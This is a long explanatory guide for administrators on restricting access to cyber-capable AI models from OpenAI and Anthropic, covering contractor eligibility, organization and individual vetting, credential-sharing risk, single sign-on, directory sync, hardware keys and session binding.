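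The subsidiary's engineers do internal work when they look after the bank's own servers. Under OpenAI's terms, it is unclear whether they count as the bank's personnel, so the bank should ask before giving them accounts. If the subsidiary also runs servers for other banks, that work is not internal use, whatever OpenAI answers. With Anthropic, the bank could add the engineers to its own Claude organization, which the published rules for Defense Access don't clearly forbid. The engineers could not use Red Team Access, because they don't belong to the named team.

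The monitoring firm is a third party on any sensible reading. Its analysts probably watch several clients' networks on the same screens, so OpenAI's consent should cover only their work for the bank. Under Anthropic's rules, the firm would do better to join the program itself and then apply to offer a managed service run by its own staff. Once the firm has its first approval, Anthropic aims to decide on the service in about a week and asks for the name of a company officer who signs off on it.

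The freelancers are the hardest group to find an access program for. Both companies' red-team tiers are closed to individuals, and Anthropic's Defense Access doesn't cover an individual's work for a client. The two might apply to Anthropic together as a small testing firm. They would need a business registered for at least a year, public information about its services, offensive security certifications for both of them, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past twelve months. The firm would also need approval for external use before testing the bank.

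The bank could instead hire them as fixed-term employees, which would make them its own personnel under OpenAI's clause 2. They would still have to join the named team for Anthropic's program, work on devices that the bank controls, and pass its background checks. For two tests a year, the bank may find it easier to have its red team run the model and give the freelancers the results.

The website scanner could qualify with Anthropic only for Defense Access, and only if data retention were on and customers had no access to the model or its raw output. OpenAI's rules for Daybreak don't allow the scanner, so the bank would have to use the Partner Program.

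### What to ask for in writing

OpenAI's onboarding confirmation should name the approved models, users, workspace and project, but an administrator with a subsidiary or outside staff needs more than that. The bank's letter to either developer should ask for:

- the legal name and country of each company whose staff the approval covers;
- whether contractors, agency workers and freelancers count as the bank's own people, and on what conditions;
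- consent for each outside firm by name, with the work it may do and the date the consent ends;
- the organization IDs, workspaces and projects that the approval covers;
- which changes to the application the developer wants to hear about.

A support agent's reply may not count as "express prior written consent", so consent should come from someone with authority to give it. The May 2025 agreement required formal notices to OpenAI to go to its legal department, so an administrator who tells only an account manager about a change may not have met the duty in clause 1.

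The bank should also ask its outside firms to name the staff they assign. OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures*, which applies to its suppliers, requires a subcontractor to submit a staffing plan at least 15 days before work starts, identifying everyone on the job. The bank could put the same requirement in its contract with the monitoring firm and extend it to replacements, since night-shift staff change often.

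With these answers, the administrator can write the list. Each entry needs the person's employer and country, the work that justifies the access, and an end date if the contract has one. The administrator should keep the original application with the list, because the developer will compare the two. Anthropic lets applicants download a copy of a submitted application but not edit it. If OpenAI hasn't answered the question about the subsidiary, the subsidiary's engineers should stay off the list, since the bank is responsible for whatever they do with its credentials.

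## Check the organization, and decide which people to check

An organization decides who goes on its list of permitted users, and the developer has to judge whether to trust those decisions. In both current programs, the developer does this mainly by checking the company and the person who applies on its behalf. It relies on the employer to vouch for other users. Developers could check every user themselves, as they already do with people who apply individually, but the checks would take time, and people waiting for access may borrow a login.

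### What a developer learns from an application

Know Your Business (KYB) verification is the corporate version of the identity checks that banks make on new customers to prevent money laundering. An outside firm typically compares the company's name, address and registration number with official registers, and may also look up its owners and search sanctions lists. OpenAI has Persona do this for Daybreak, then reviews the company's eligibility and suitability itself. Anthropic asks for the same basic company details and the identity of the person applying.

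| Step | What the developer learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Application form | What the company plans to do with the model, and who signed | Whether the plan will change after approval |
| ID check on the applicant | That the applicant is a real person with that name | Who else will use the model |
| KYB verification | That the company exists and its details match the registers | Who works there |
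| Eligibility review | That the stated purpose and the company's record fit the tier | Whether each user will keep to that purpose |
| Attestation of security controls | That the company formally claims to have them | Whether they work |

These steps can't show who will later use the model, and they leave the developer knowing only one person fairly well. The August version of OpenAI's form required the signer to declare that the answers were accurate to the best of their knowledge after careful inquiry, that they had authority to sign for the customer, and that they had obtained every internal approval. The signer then completed a short ID check. That person may be a purchasing manager who never uses the model, so the security lead should go through the answers with them before they sign.

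OpenAI has relied on one person's ID before. In April 2025 it introduced Verified Organization, a check for customers who wanted its more advanced models through the API. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that the customer had to supply a government ID, and that each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. The limit makes it harder for one person to verify many companies, but OpenAI learns nothing from the ID about a company's other staff. Avivah Litan of the research firm Gartner made a similar point in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*, saying that OpenAI was verifying organizations and not individual users. Her point mostly still applies to Daybreak, although OpenAI also reviews the purpose and approves particular accounts there.

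Anthropic examines a company's record more closely when the company applies for Red Team Access. An established testing firm must show one proof in its own name, such as a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for finding a software flaw listed in the public CVE catalogue. An in-house team needs evidence of the company's security program, such as a current ISO 27001 certificate, and evidence of its own skill. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently and usually doesn't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. These are sensible tests of a company, but the researcher who earned the CVE credit may have since left. An in-house team can also meet the skill requirement with a redacted test report, which may reveal little about any one member.

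An attestation is a formal statement that a control is in place. Applicants for Anthropic's two higher tiers attest, among other things, that staff use company-domain accounts and company-controlled devices, and that the company runs background checks. Anthropic's software can test some settings, and it keeps a workspace inactive until those settings comply, but it can't verify background checks. Anthropic's program rules don't specify what a check must cover or how recent it must be, so a bank that searches criminal records every year and a startup that calls one former employer could both attest in good faith that they run background checks.

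OpenAI tells applicants that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse and that they work alongside its other safeguards. The same seems true of organization-level vetting in general, which keeps out companies with no real security work and makes somebody answerable for the ones it lets in.

### Employees face fewer checks than individual applicants

Individual applicants have to prove who they are. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID check, further identity checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device, with Persona running the process. OpenAI rejects applicants whose verification shows they are under 18. An approved individual who loses access because their account security lapsed has to verify their identity again. Anthropic requires individuals to have their physical ID ready, not a photocopy,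 and may ask for a live selfie.

Neither company describes a similar check on each employee of an approved organization. OpenAI comes closer, because it approves specific end-user IDs and mentions an "approved user list" in its troubleshooting advice. OpenAI therefore knows which accounts to expect, but the employer decides who gets them. OpenAI says enterprise verification "may be handled" through the organization's intake, so it may check some employees directly.

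Anthropic knows less about the individuals than about the organization, because it doesn't ask for a list of a red team's members. Everyone added must meet the tier's security requirements, but Anthropic relies on the customer to confirm this. The joint review with the US government for Specialized Access may cover named people, though Anthropic describes only a review of the organization.

As a result, a freelance researcher has to show Anthropic a passport or similar document to get the lowest tier of access, while an engineer at a large company may use Red Team Access without showing Anthropic anything. This makes some sense, because the employer has interviewed the engineer, pays them and sees their work. It probably knows them better than an AI developer could from a photograph of a passport, and it can also discipline them.

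One company can have users approved through both routes. Someone with individual Daybreak Blue approval must still meet the individual requirements even as a member of a ChatGPT Business workspace, so two colleagues could both have Blue even though OpenAI has checked only one of them. An administrator who counts only the people approved through the company will miss anyone approved individually. The easiest way to find out is to ask staff whether they have applied on their own.

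### The Daybreak Blue verification error

Individual checks can go wrong too. OpenAI has acknowledged a technical issue in its verification process that affected some individual Daybreak Blue accounts. It corrected the issue, removed access from those accounts and apologized, calling it "our error". It emailed the users, asking them to verify again and reapply under the current requirements, and warned that approval was not guaranteed.

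OpenAI hasn't said when this happened, how many accounts it affected or what the fault was. Since it withdrew access and asked people to start again, it may have approved some accounts that had not properly completed the check, or lost or corrupted the records of people who had. The notice doesn't mention misuse. It covers only individual accounts, so it isn't evidence about employees who got access through an organization.

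The people affected in this case had done nothing wrong, but they lost a tool they may have relied on for work, and OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision. If OpenAI checked every employee in the same way, a similar fault could lock out half of a customer's security team in the middle of an incident. On the other hand, wrongly approving an organization admits everyone its administrator chooses to add, rather than the single account admitted by a mistaken check on an individual.

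### How the number of users changes the risk

Even when the organization and every user are genuine, a user may give a colleague access. If each user has a 1 percent chance of doing this in a year (the earlier calculation assumed 2 percent) and users act independently, the chance of at least one case among *n* users that year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

Credential sharing tends to cluster within teams, so the table below adds an extreme alternative with teams of ten, in which either everyone on a team shares credentials (a 1 percent chance) or no one does.

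| Users | Chance of at least one case, if people act independently | Chance if teams of ten act together | Average number of people who share per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 63% | 9.6% | 1 |
| 500 | 99% | 39% | 5 |

The average number of people who share is the same in both cases. Real organizations probably fall somewhere between the two columns. A cause that affects everyone, such as a month-long wait for seats, could push the risk above both columns by raising the 1 percent.

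A developer faces more cases than any one approved organization does. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing in June. If each firm had only ten users and the 1 percent rate held, Anthropic could expect about 20 people a year to let someone else in. Most of them would be letting in a colleague with ordinary work to do, so this is not an estimate of harm.

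To bring a 500-person organization's yearly chance of login sharing below 10 percent, each person's chance would have to fall to about 1 in 4,700. Identity checks are unlikely to achieve that, because they confirm who the named user is but don't stop that person from lending a login. They may lower each person's chance a little from 1 percent, since people have more to lose when the developer knows their names, but a large organization should assume that sharing will happen and plan to detect it.

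### How pathogen laboratories check both

The US select agent program regulates laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run it. A laboratory registers and names a "responsible official", whose job is similar to an administrator's at an approved organization. The FBI then assesses each person who needs access, using fingerprints and government records. US law bars several groups, including fugitives, people convicted of serious crimes and most nationals of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. An approval lasts at most three years.

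For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also judge whether each person is suitable before granting access, and must keep assessing them afterwards, partly through reports from colleagues. This division of work is sensible because the laboratory can't search federal criminal databases but is better placed than the FBI to notice when a technician starts behaving oddly. Similarly, an AI developer, or a firm such as Persona, could confirm identity and check sanctions lists, while the approved organization judges whether each person needs the model and can be trusted with it.

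Under the program's regulations, a person has access if they could get hold of an agent, even if they never do, so someone with a key to the freezer needs approval. For a restricted model, the same rule would cover any administrator who could add themselves to the approved workspace and anyone who can read an API key. Anthropic already does part of this by counting every administrator toward its caps.

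The regulations also forbid approved people from sharing keycards or passwords. Cleaners and repair workers without approval may work near the agents only if an approved person escorts them the whole time. An approved engineer who reads an unapproved colleague's request before running it acts somewhat like an escort.

Individual checks would probably achieve less for AI models than they do for pathogens, even if developers copied the select agent program's procedure exactly. That program covers a few hundred institutions, and its samples stay in guarded rooms, so the FBI's assessment is one barrier among several. A user of a restricted model may work from home and can pass on an answer in a chat message. Breaking the laboratory rules can also be a federal crime, whereas an AI developer can usually only end the contract or sue.

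### What happened when access depended on nationality

US export law has long had a rule that showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States generally counts as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". A company that holds such technology therefore has to know the nationality of everyone who can see it, not just the customer's address.

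On June 12, 2026, the US government applied this approach to two AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane, and switched off both models for all customers. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign persons at such short notice, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted.

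National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reported that, to comply, customers would have had to find every user who was a foreign national and every internal tool that sent requests to the models automatically, since a foreign employee or contractor might use such a tool without ever logging in to the model. A company that had verified each user's passport could have identified the foreign nationals among its users, but not necessarily the tools.

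The government dealt with the problem by going back to approving organizations. Two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quoted his letter, which lifted the license requirement for the entities on an attached list "and their foreign national employees". Once Anthropic restored an employer's access, an engineer who had been unable to use the model could use it again because of where they worked. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, 18 days after they began.

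The episode is weak evidence that individual checks are desirable, because nationality is a poor predictor of whether a person will misuse a model. But it does show that a developer can't apply a rule about individuals if it only has records about companies. The personnel department often already has citizenship or work-permit records, so administrators can prepare by finding out whom to ask there instead of collecting passports themselves. If a similar order came, the organization could then tell the developer within hours which people the order affected.

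### The arguments over checking every user

The main reason to check people individually is that an organization's approval stays in place while its staff changes. A company that a developer examined in May could have new engineers, a new team lead and contractors in roles that employees used to hold by December. Under both programs, the developer relies on the company to keep its checks as strict as they were when it applied.

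Employers' own checks can fail, even at companies that specialize in security. In July 2024 the US security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that a software engineer it had hired was a North Korean using a stolen American identity. He had passed a background check and four video interviews. KnowBe4 reported that it caught him when he loaded malware onto his work laptop soon after it arrived. If an approved organization made the same mistake, the impostor would have a proper account, and neither the list nor the developer's records would look wrong. A second check might have caught the KnowBe4 hire's stolen identity, or he might have passed that too.

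A developer that knows its users only by organization also can't recognize a person who moves between organizations. Suppose an approved company dismisses an analyst for misusing a restricted model, and another approved company hires them. The new employer may never hear the reason, and the developer sees an unfamiliar account. Verifying individuals would let the developer recognize the analyst, but it would also amount to a private blacklist. The analyst would need a way to challenge a wrong entry, and OpenAI's handling of Daybreak Blue isn't encouraging on that point.

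The first objection is cost. This matters little in the higher tiers, where caps keep the number of users small and customers say they already run background checks. It matters more in Defense Access, where a company may have hundreds of users. Checking them also brings less benefit, because that tier's safeguards still blocked most attempts in the Opus 5.5 test. A developer that can afford to check only some people should start with the higher tiers.

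Delay is a more serious problem. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, and it warns that red-team reviews are currently taking longer. An administrator can add a colleague as soon as they need access. If every new user had to wait for the developer's approval, some would borrow a login in the meantime, as hospital staff without accounts do. In the example above, if delay raised each person's chance of sharing from 1 to 2 percent, the chance that at least one person in a 100-person organization shares would rise from 63 to 87 percent.

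One answer is to verify people before they need the model, for example when they join the security team. Another is to give new employees a lower tier to use while they wait, as Anthropic already does for organizations. Neither helps with a consultant who arrives in the middle of an attack. In that case, the best option is probably to have an approved colleague run the requests.

Privacy is harder to deal with. A firm that verified every user would hold identity documents for thousands of security professionals, and intelligence services would want to know who these people are. The Mercor breach makes this a realistic concern. The firm could reduce the risk by telling the developer only whether a person passed and then deleting the documents, though users would have to trust it to do both.

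European employers also face a legal limit. Article 10 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows them to process criminal records only under official control or where EU or national law authorizes it. The European bank from the earlier example may therefore be unable to search criminal records for its whole red team, so it should ask Anthropic what kind of background check will satisfy the program before it attests to one.

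Individual checks could also leave out defenders who have the least help. In 2025, proponents of "differential access", the idea that developers should arrange access to AI so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do, set out a detailed version that favored stricter conditions as a model's abilities grow. Conditions for risky models could include background checks on named staff and regular renewal, and access to the riskiest models could be limited to secured terminals in controlled buildings. The proponents also warned that a complicated process slows down legitimate defenders, and that schools, water utilities and hospitals, which attackers often target, may lack the staff to get through it.

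Their answer was to give priority to defenders whose work protects many others, such as software suppliers and companies that run security for clients. A water utility then benefits without applying for access itself. Anthropic's approval of managed services follows the same reasoning, but the utility still has to pay a provider and accept its schedule. Because the provider's staff work on many clients' systems, they would also be the people most worth checking individually.

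The same proposal included an independent body that could accredit individuals as qualified security experts, and developers could accept its decision. This would help small defenders directly, since a freelance tester might verify once and use the result with several clients and developers. It might also give developers a reason to open their red-team tiers to individuals. The body would need funding and a way to withdraw approval quickly, and it might favor people who can afford expensive certificates.

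Some newer proposals still focus on organizations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that regulators sort AI systems into three levels of access. The middle level requires some users to register and identify themselves. The top level is for vetted organizations and requires identity checks and records that trace each use to an accountable party. The paper doesn't specify whether that party must be a person. If a company is enough, the proposal leaves the same gap as the current programs.

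The last objection is that a verified user can still misuse or lend access. Litan told IT Brew that verifying user accounts isn't enough because criminals hijack the credential of someone already logged in, and she recommended looking for unusual behavior instead. This is a good reason not to rely on vetting alone, but vetting still helps. An investigator who finds strange activity needs to know whose account it was, and a verified name is a better start than a username that an administrator typed in.

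### Which people to check first

Individual identity checks by developers seem worthwhile for everyone in the highest tiers and for the administrators who can add others, because these groups are small and have a lot of access. The lowest tier has more people, so developers could leave those checks to employers but specify what a check must include at minimum and when it expires. Developers would also learn more by asking an organization to report how many people it has checked, and when, than by accepting a general attestation.

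An administrator can start checking people without waiting for the developers to change their rules. The first people to check are the other administrators, because an impostor among them could approve anyone. Next come users of the higher tiers, for whom Anthropic already requires background checks, followed by staff whom nobody at the organization has met in person and agency workers whom another company checked. For remote staff, a manager who interviewed the person could confirm on a video call that the same person is now asking for access. This would catch some substitutions, but not someone who used a false identity from the start.

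For everyone else, it is usually enough to confirm with the personnel department that the person works there, and with their manager that their job requires the model. The administrator should repeat these checks when someone changes role, because an engineer who moves from the red team to product development keeps the same name and email address but may no longer have a valid need for the model. The list should show the date of each check and who made it. It shouldn't contain copies of passports or criminal records, which the administrator doesn't need and would have to protect.

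## Give each person a seat tied to a device

An administrator with a list of vetted people still has to make sure that only the owner of each account can sign in to it. Account and role settings control who can use the restricted model. A hardware key ties the sign-in to a physical object, which is harder to pass to a colleague than a password. OpenAI has published its Daybreak settings in detail, and several are easy to get wrong.

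### Require single sign-on

With single sign-on (SSO), people sign in through their employer's identity provider, often a product such as Microsoft Entra ID or Okta, which confirms their identity to outside services. The organization can then set sign-in rules and close accounts in one place. SSO may also make people warier of lending a password, because the same password opens their email.

OpenAI lets an administrator set SSO to Required, Optional or Off. It recommends that the administrator prove that the company controls its email domain, connect the identity provider, and test the connection in a private browser window while the setting is still Optional. Before choosing Required, the administrator should confirm that another administrator can get in if the connection fails. Off disables SSO for that product, rather than just not enforcing it, and can sign people out.

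Requiring SSO still leaves gaps. ChatGPT and the API platform have separate policies, so an administrator can require SSO for one and forget the other. OpenAI tells customers to enforce it in every organization or workspace where they use Daybreak Red. In ChatGPT, the requirement covers only members with email addresses on domains the company has verified, so a guest with another address may be able to sign in some other way. Blocking invitations to outside domains doesn't remove guests who have already joined or cancel invitations already sent. The administrator should check the member list for outside addresses before turning Daybreak on.

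### Turn the restricted tier on for one role

The safest setup leaves Daybreak off for the workspace. An owner checks that Red and Blue are off in the default settings, then turns Blue on in a role made for the people on the list. The change takes about ten minutes. The best test is to sign in with an ordinary member's account that should not have Daybreak, since an owner's account may have permissions that members lack.

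A member can have several roles, some of them through groups. *RBAC Settings Recommendations for Edu* (2025), which also covers Enterprise workspaces, says that a member's permissions are the union of all their roles, and that a role allowing a feature overrides one denying it. If the European bank gave the Daybreak role to its Security group, which includes the night monitoring firm's analysts, it couldn't keep the analysts out by adding a second role that forbids Daybreak. It would have to remove them from the group or give the Daybreak role to a smaller group without them.

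Groups can also have their own managers. OpenAI's *Managing groups and group managers in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes a group manager as a member who can do certain administrative tasks for one group without being a workspace administrator. If those tasks include adding people, the manager of the Daybreak group can give others access to the restricted model, so the bank should check that person as carefully as it checks its administrators.

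Blue can also give more access in workspaces approved for Red. By November 30, OpenAI had changed its rules so that Blue users in those workspaces can get fewer refusals from some models, including GPT-6 Astra, while Blue users elsewhere still get the standard safeguards. If the bank wins Red approval for its 12 red-team members, the other 48 security staff could gain this extra access through their ordinary Blue role. The bank could avoid this by asking OpenAI to approve a separate workspace for the red team.

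A company also applies only once. Approval through the API covers ChatGPT and Codex, and vice versa, so an organization that plans to use only ChatGPT should check that no API project has Daybreak turned on.

### Enroll staff and contractors separately

The security lead approves a list of staff, who can join the Daybreak group through the identity provider. Each person needs their own account, and it can't be registered to a shared mailbox.

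Contractors need their own group. For its API platform, OpenAI suggests a contractors' group with no organization-wide role, whose members receive narrow roles in particular projects. This keeps contractors from getting access through permissions meant for all employees, and it lets the administrator review or close the whole group at once. Each account should close on the end date in the list.

The bank also has to decide whether a contractor joins as a guest, under their own firm's email address, or gets an account in the bank's identity system. A guest is easy to recognize as an outsider, but the SSO rule may not cover them. An internal account puts the contractor under the bank's sign-in rules, but makes them look like any other employee to the developer. The internal account seems the better choice once the developer has agreed in writing to the contractor's access. Many companies add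 a prefix such as "ext" to contractors' addresses, which would let the developer's reviewers tell them apart from employees.

### Remove leavers through directory sync

Directory sync copies changes in the employer's list of staff to an outside service. Most products do this with a protocol called SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management). OpenAI's *Understanding Your Ideal User Management Setup* explains that SCIM sends invitations and removes accounts, while SSO checks people when they sign in. An organization with SSO alone can stop a former employee from signing in again, but the person may remain a member of the workspace until somebody removes them.

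OpenAI also offers automatic account creation, which adds anyone with the company's email domain to the workspace when they first sign in. OpenAI advises against it for companies that want to approve each user. Turning it off later doesn't remove people already added. People added this way don't get Daybreak as long as its workspace default is off, but with the default on, every new hire would get it, as on Anthropic's Team plan.

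Removing someone from a group may not remove them from the service. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, warns that a user who leaves a synced group in its product loses their workspace membership but stays in the organization. To remove them fully, an administrator has to deactivate them in the identity provider or unassign them from the application.

Sync also takes time. LangChain puts a Microsoft Entra ID sync cycle at about 40 minutes, and OpenAI says role and group changes on its API platform can take up to 30 minutes. If one delay follows the other, a dismissed employee could keep access for about 70 minutes. When someone is leaving on bad terms, the administrator should manually remove the account and end its open sessions before the dismissal meeting.

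People who change jobs inside the company are easier to miss, because nothing closes their account. Their access ends automatically if the group follows job titles in the personnel system, but if an administrator added them by hand, somebody has to remember to remove them. Directory sync also can't revoke an individual Daybreak approval that an employee holds on a personal account.

### What the developer learns from single sign-on

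When one of the bank's analysts opens ChatGPT, the bank's identity provider checks their identity and sends OpenAI a signed message. OpenAI verifies the signature with a certificate the bank supplied during setup, then matches the email address in the message to an account. OpenAI requires one stable email address for each person, but not a first or last name.

The signature shows that the message came from the bank's system, but it doesn't identify the person at the keyboard. If five analysts shared an account called "nightdesk", each would produce a valid message with the same address. A valid message also doesn't show that the analyst used a hardware key. OpenAI leaves multi-factor authentication (a second proof besides the password) and device rules to the customer's identity provider. The common sign-in standards have an optional field for the sign-in method, but the employer's server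 fills it in, so a developer that required the field would still have to trust the employer.

Administrators of the identity provider can also create accounts and reset sign-in methods. A dishonest administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's login, could therefore sign in as a seemingly legitimate user to any service that trusts the bank. These administrators may work in general IT support and not be on the list of Daybreak users, so the bank should include them in its checks.

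A developer could get more direct evidence by having each user register a hardware key with the developer as well as the employer. OpenAI does something close to this for individuals but, judging by its published rules, not for organizations.

### How a hardware key answers a challenge

A hardware key is a small device, usually the size of a USB stick, that follows a standard called FIDO2. It contains a chip that can create secrets and use them but is built never to release them. Registration and sign-in work as follows:

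1. At registration, the identity provider sends its domain name and a random number, called a challenge.
2. The person touches the key and usually enters a PIN. The key creates a new pair of linked numbers for that domain, one private and one public.
3. The key sends out the public number, which the identity provider stores with the person's account. The private number stays in the chip.
4. At each later sign-in, the identity provider sends a fresh challenge, and the browser adds the address of the site that asked for it.
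5. After another touch and usually the PIN, the key uses the private number to sign this data.
6. The identity provider checks the signature with the public number it stored.

The key signs the data *m*, which contains the challenge and the site's address, by computing *s* = Sign(private, *m*). The identity provider accepts the sign-in only if Verify(public, *m*, *s*) holds. Computing *s* without the private number is infeasible. Each challenge is new, so an eavesdropper can't reuse a recorded signature. A fake sign-in page fails because the browser reports the page's real address, and the key has no credential for that address.

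The key checks the PIN itself, so the identity provider can confirm only that whoever used the key knew the PIN. A colleague who borrows the key and knows the PIN can sign in. Some keys read a fingerprint instead, which makes them harder to lend.

### Attestation and synced passkeys

Attestation shows only what kind of device holds the private number. At registration, a key can also sign the new public number with a second secret that the manufacturer installed. A certificate links this second secret to a device model. Manufacturers normally give the same attestation secret to at least 100,000 units so that websites can't use it to track individual owners. The service can therefore learn that a credential is on a device model whose private numbers can't leave the chip, but it learns nothing about the owner.

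OpenAI uses attestation in its checks on individual Daybreak users. When a user adds a new key, OpenAI must be able to verify the signed information about the key's model. If the browser asks permission to share that information, the user must agree. Two TrustKey models, the T110 and T120, are currently ineligible.

A passkey is a FIDO credential that replaces a password. It can be stored on a hardware key or in software, and Apple, Google and several password managers sync software passkeys, in encrypted form, to all of a person's devices. A synced passkey resists fake websites about as well as a hardware key does, because the browser checks the site's address in the same way. It is weaker evidence that only one person holds the credential, because a sign-in shows only that somebody had one of the copies, and Apple lets people share passkeys with others. A hardware credential can be in only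 one place at a time, so a person who lends the key has to go without it.

However, an account can have several keys registered, and a holder could lend a spare. The organization should issue the keys itself, record who received each one, and occasionally check that record against the keys registered to each account.

### OpenAI's rule for individuals

OpenAI changed its rule for individuals several times in 2026. On April 30, *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that individuals who used OpenAI's most capable and permissive cyber models would need to turn on Advanced Account Security from June 1. Software passkeys were still enough then. By July, OpenAI was requiring a hardware key, with a deadline of September 1. *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that anyone who missed the deadline would go back to default access.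 OpenAI later moved the deadline for existing users to October 1, apparently without saying why.

The rule builds on a setting that OpenAI offers for personal accounts. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, the setting disables passwords, codes sent by email or text message, and the usual account recovery. The user needs at least two secure sign-in methods, one of which works across devices. For Daybreak, one of the two must be a compatible hardware key, and the other can be a passkey on a phone or in a password manager.

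Someone who loses every sign-in method must use a recovery key, a single-use code saved during setup. The account stays locked for 48 hours after they enter it. OpenAI presents the wait as a security measure, and it probably gives the real owner time to notice a thief's attempt. But OpenAI's support staff can't shorten the wait, so a researcher who loses their keys during an incident may miss the rest of the incident. A second hardware key, which OpenAI recommends but doesn't require, prevents most of these lockouts.

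Individual approval depends on Advanced Account Security, which isn't available for enterprise-managed accounts or accounts on a domain that a company has verified and claimed. If an employee with individual approval uses a work address and the company later takes over management of that account, OpenAI may disable the setting, and the employee could lose Daybreak. An administrator who plans to claim a domain should first ask who has individual approval.

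### What organizations must do

Organizations have their own onboarding process. In April, OpenAI let them attest that their SSO included phishing-resistant authentication (hardware keys or passkeys) instead of using Advanced Account Security.

OpenAI's November 2026 enterprise onboarding guide doesn't mention that attestation. It requires customers to enforce SSO wherever they use Daybreak Red and, by default, requires anyone using GPT-6 Cyber through the API to connect from approved internet addresses. It sets no sign-in requirement for Blue. OpenAI verifies a "required security setup" before it opens access to GPT-6 Cyber, but hasn't published everything the setup includes.

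Under these published rules, a bank's red team could sign in to Daybreak Red through SSO with a password and a texted code, while a freelancer using Blue, the lower tier, needs a hardware key. OpenAI may privately ask organizations for more, or the April attestation may still apply, so the bank should ask OpenAI. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the standard, reports that OpenAI uses hardware keys to protect its own staff.

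The bank has good reason to issue hardware keys whatever the answer, since OpenAI's addendum makes it responsible for everything done under its credentials. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* raises two objections, that keys cost money to ship and replace and that they are inconvenient for automated work and emergency access. The cost is small for a few dozen people. Emergency access is the stronger objection, and the bank can prepare for it by enrolling everyone on the on-call rota in advance and keeping a spare key for each person in an office safe.

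The procedure for replacing a lost key should be as secure as the key itself. In August 2023, Okta warned that callers had persuaded customers' IT help desks to reset all the sign-in methods of highly privileged users. If a help desk replaces hardware keys after only a phone call, an attacker can get one by impersonating a user. Staff who register a first or replacement key should require a manager to confirm the person's identity on video or face to face, because whoever holds the key can sign in as that user.

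### Protecting the session after sign-in

A hardware key protects only the sign-in. The website then gives the browser a token, often in a cookie, so the person doesn't have to touch the key for every request. Most of these are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. In December 2022, malware on a laptop at CircleCI, a company that automates software builds, stole an employee's session after the employee had passed two-factor authentication. The attacker could then act as that employee from another machine.

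OpenAI shortens sessions for accounts with Advanced Account Security, which limits how long a stolen token works. A more thorough remedy is to bind the token to a key on the user's device, so that a copy of the token alone is useless. There are three main methods:

- **Mutual TLS** (RFC 8705, 2020). Both ends of an encrypted connection present a certificate, and the token contains a fingerprint of the client's certificate. The server rejects the token if it arrives over a connection with a different certificate.
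- **DPoP** (RFC 9449, 2023), short for "demonstrating proof of possession". The program creates its own key pair and attaches a signed note to each request, stating the request's method, address and time. The token contains a fingerprint of the public key, so the server can check that the signer is the program that received the token.
- **Device Bound Session Credentials**, a proposal from Google for websites. The browser creates a key pair at sign-in and keeps the private key in the computer's security chip where it can. The website issues cookies that last only minutes, and the browser has to sign a new challenge to get the next one.

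DPoP doesn't require the program to keep its private key in hardware, so malware that can read the program's files might take the key along with the token. None of the three stops malware that stays on the machine and sends requests from there.

Deployment in 2026 is uneven. Banks widely use mutual TLS in the interfaces that give other firms access to customer accounts, but it is difficult to use on networks where a proxy decrypts traffic for inspection, because the proxy breaks the direct connection. Okta supports DPoP, and the social network Bluesky requires it for apps that sign in on a user's behalf. Google tested Device Bound Session Credentials with its business customers in 2025 and released them in Chrome on Windows in April 2026, but each website has to add support. OpenAI's API platform has mutual TLS settings, but they apply more to programs than to people. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic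 appears to have announced token binding for ordinary user sessions, so a customer should assume that a copied session may work elsewhere until it expires.

Managed-device checks are easier to get. The identity provider allows sign-ins only from computers the company controls, identified by a certificate or management software. Anthropic already asks applicants for its higher tiers to attest that staff use such devices. In most setups, the check happens only at sign-in and covers only people who sign in through that identity provider. It also doesn't stop a colleague from using someone else's credentials on their own company laptop, unless the rule requires the laptop to be assigned to the person whose account is used.

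### Effect on the five routes

The table below shows how each measure affects the five routes by which access spreads. "Costlier" means the route still works but takes more effort or carries more risk of discovery.

| Measure | Lent login | Shared team account | Contractor or subsidiary | Resale or pass-through | Stolen credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required SSO | Costlier | Costlier | Open | Open | Costlier |
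| Restricted tier on for one role | Open | Open | Closed for accidental access | Open | Open |
| Directory sync | Open | Open | Closed once the person leaves the directory | Open | Closed for leavers' accounts |
| Hardware key | Costlier | Costlier | Open | Open | Closed for passwords, open for sessions |
| Managed-device check | Costlier | Costlier | Costlier | Open | Costlier |
| Bound session | Costlier | Costlier | Open | Open | Closed for copied tokens |

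None of these measures prevents resale or keeps out a contractor whom the bank enrolled without asking the developer, because the people involved have valid accounts.

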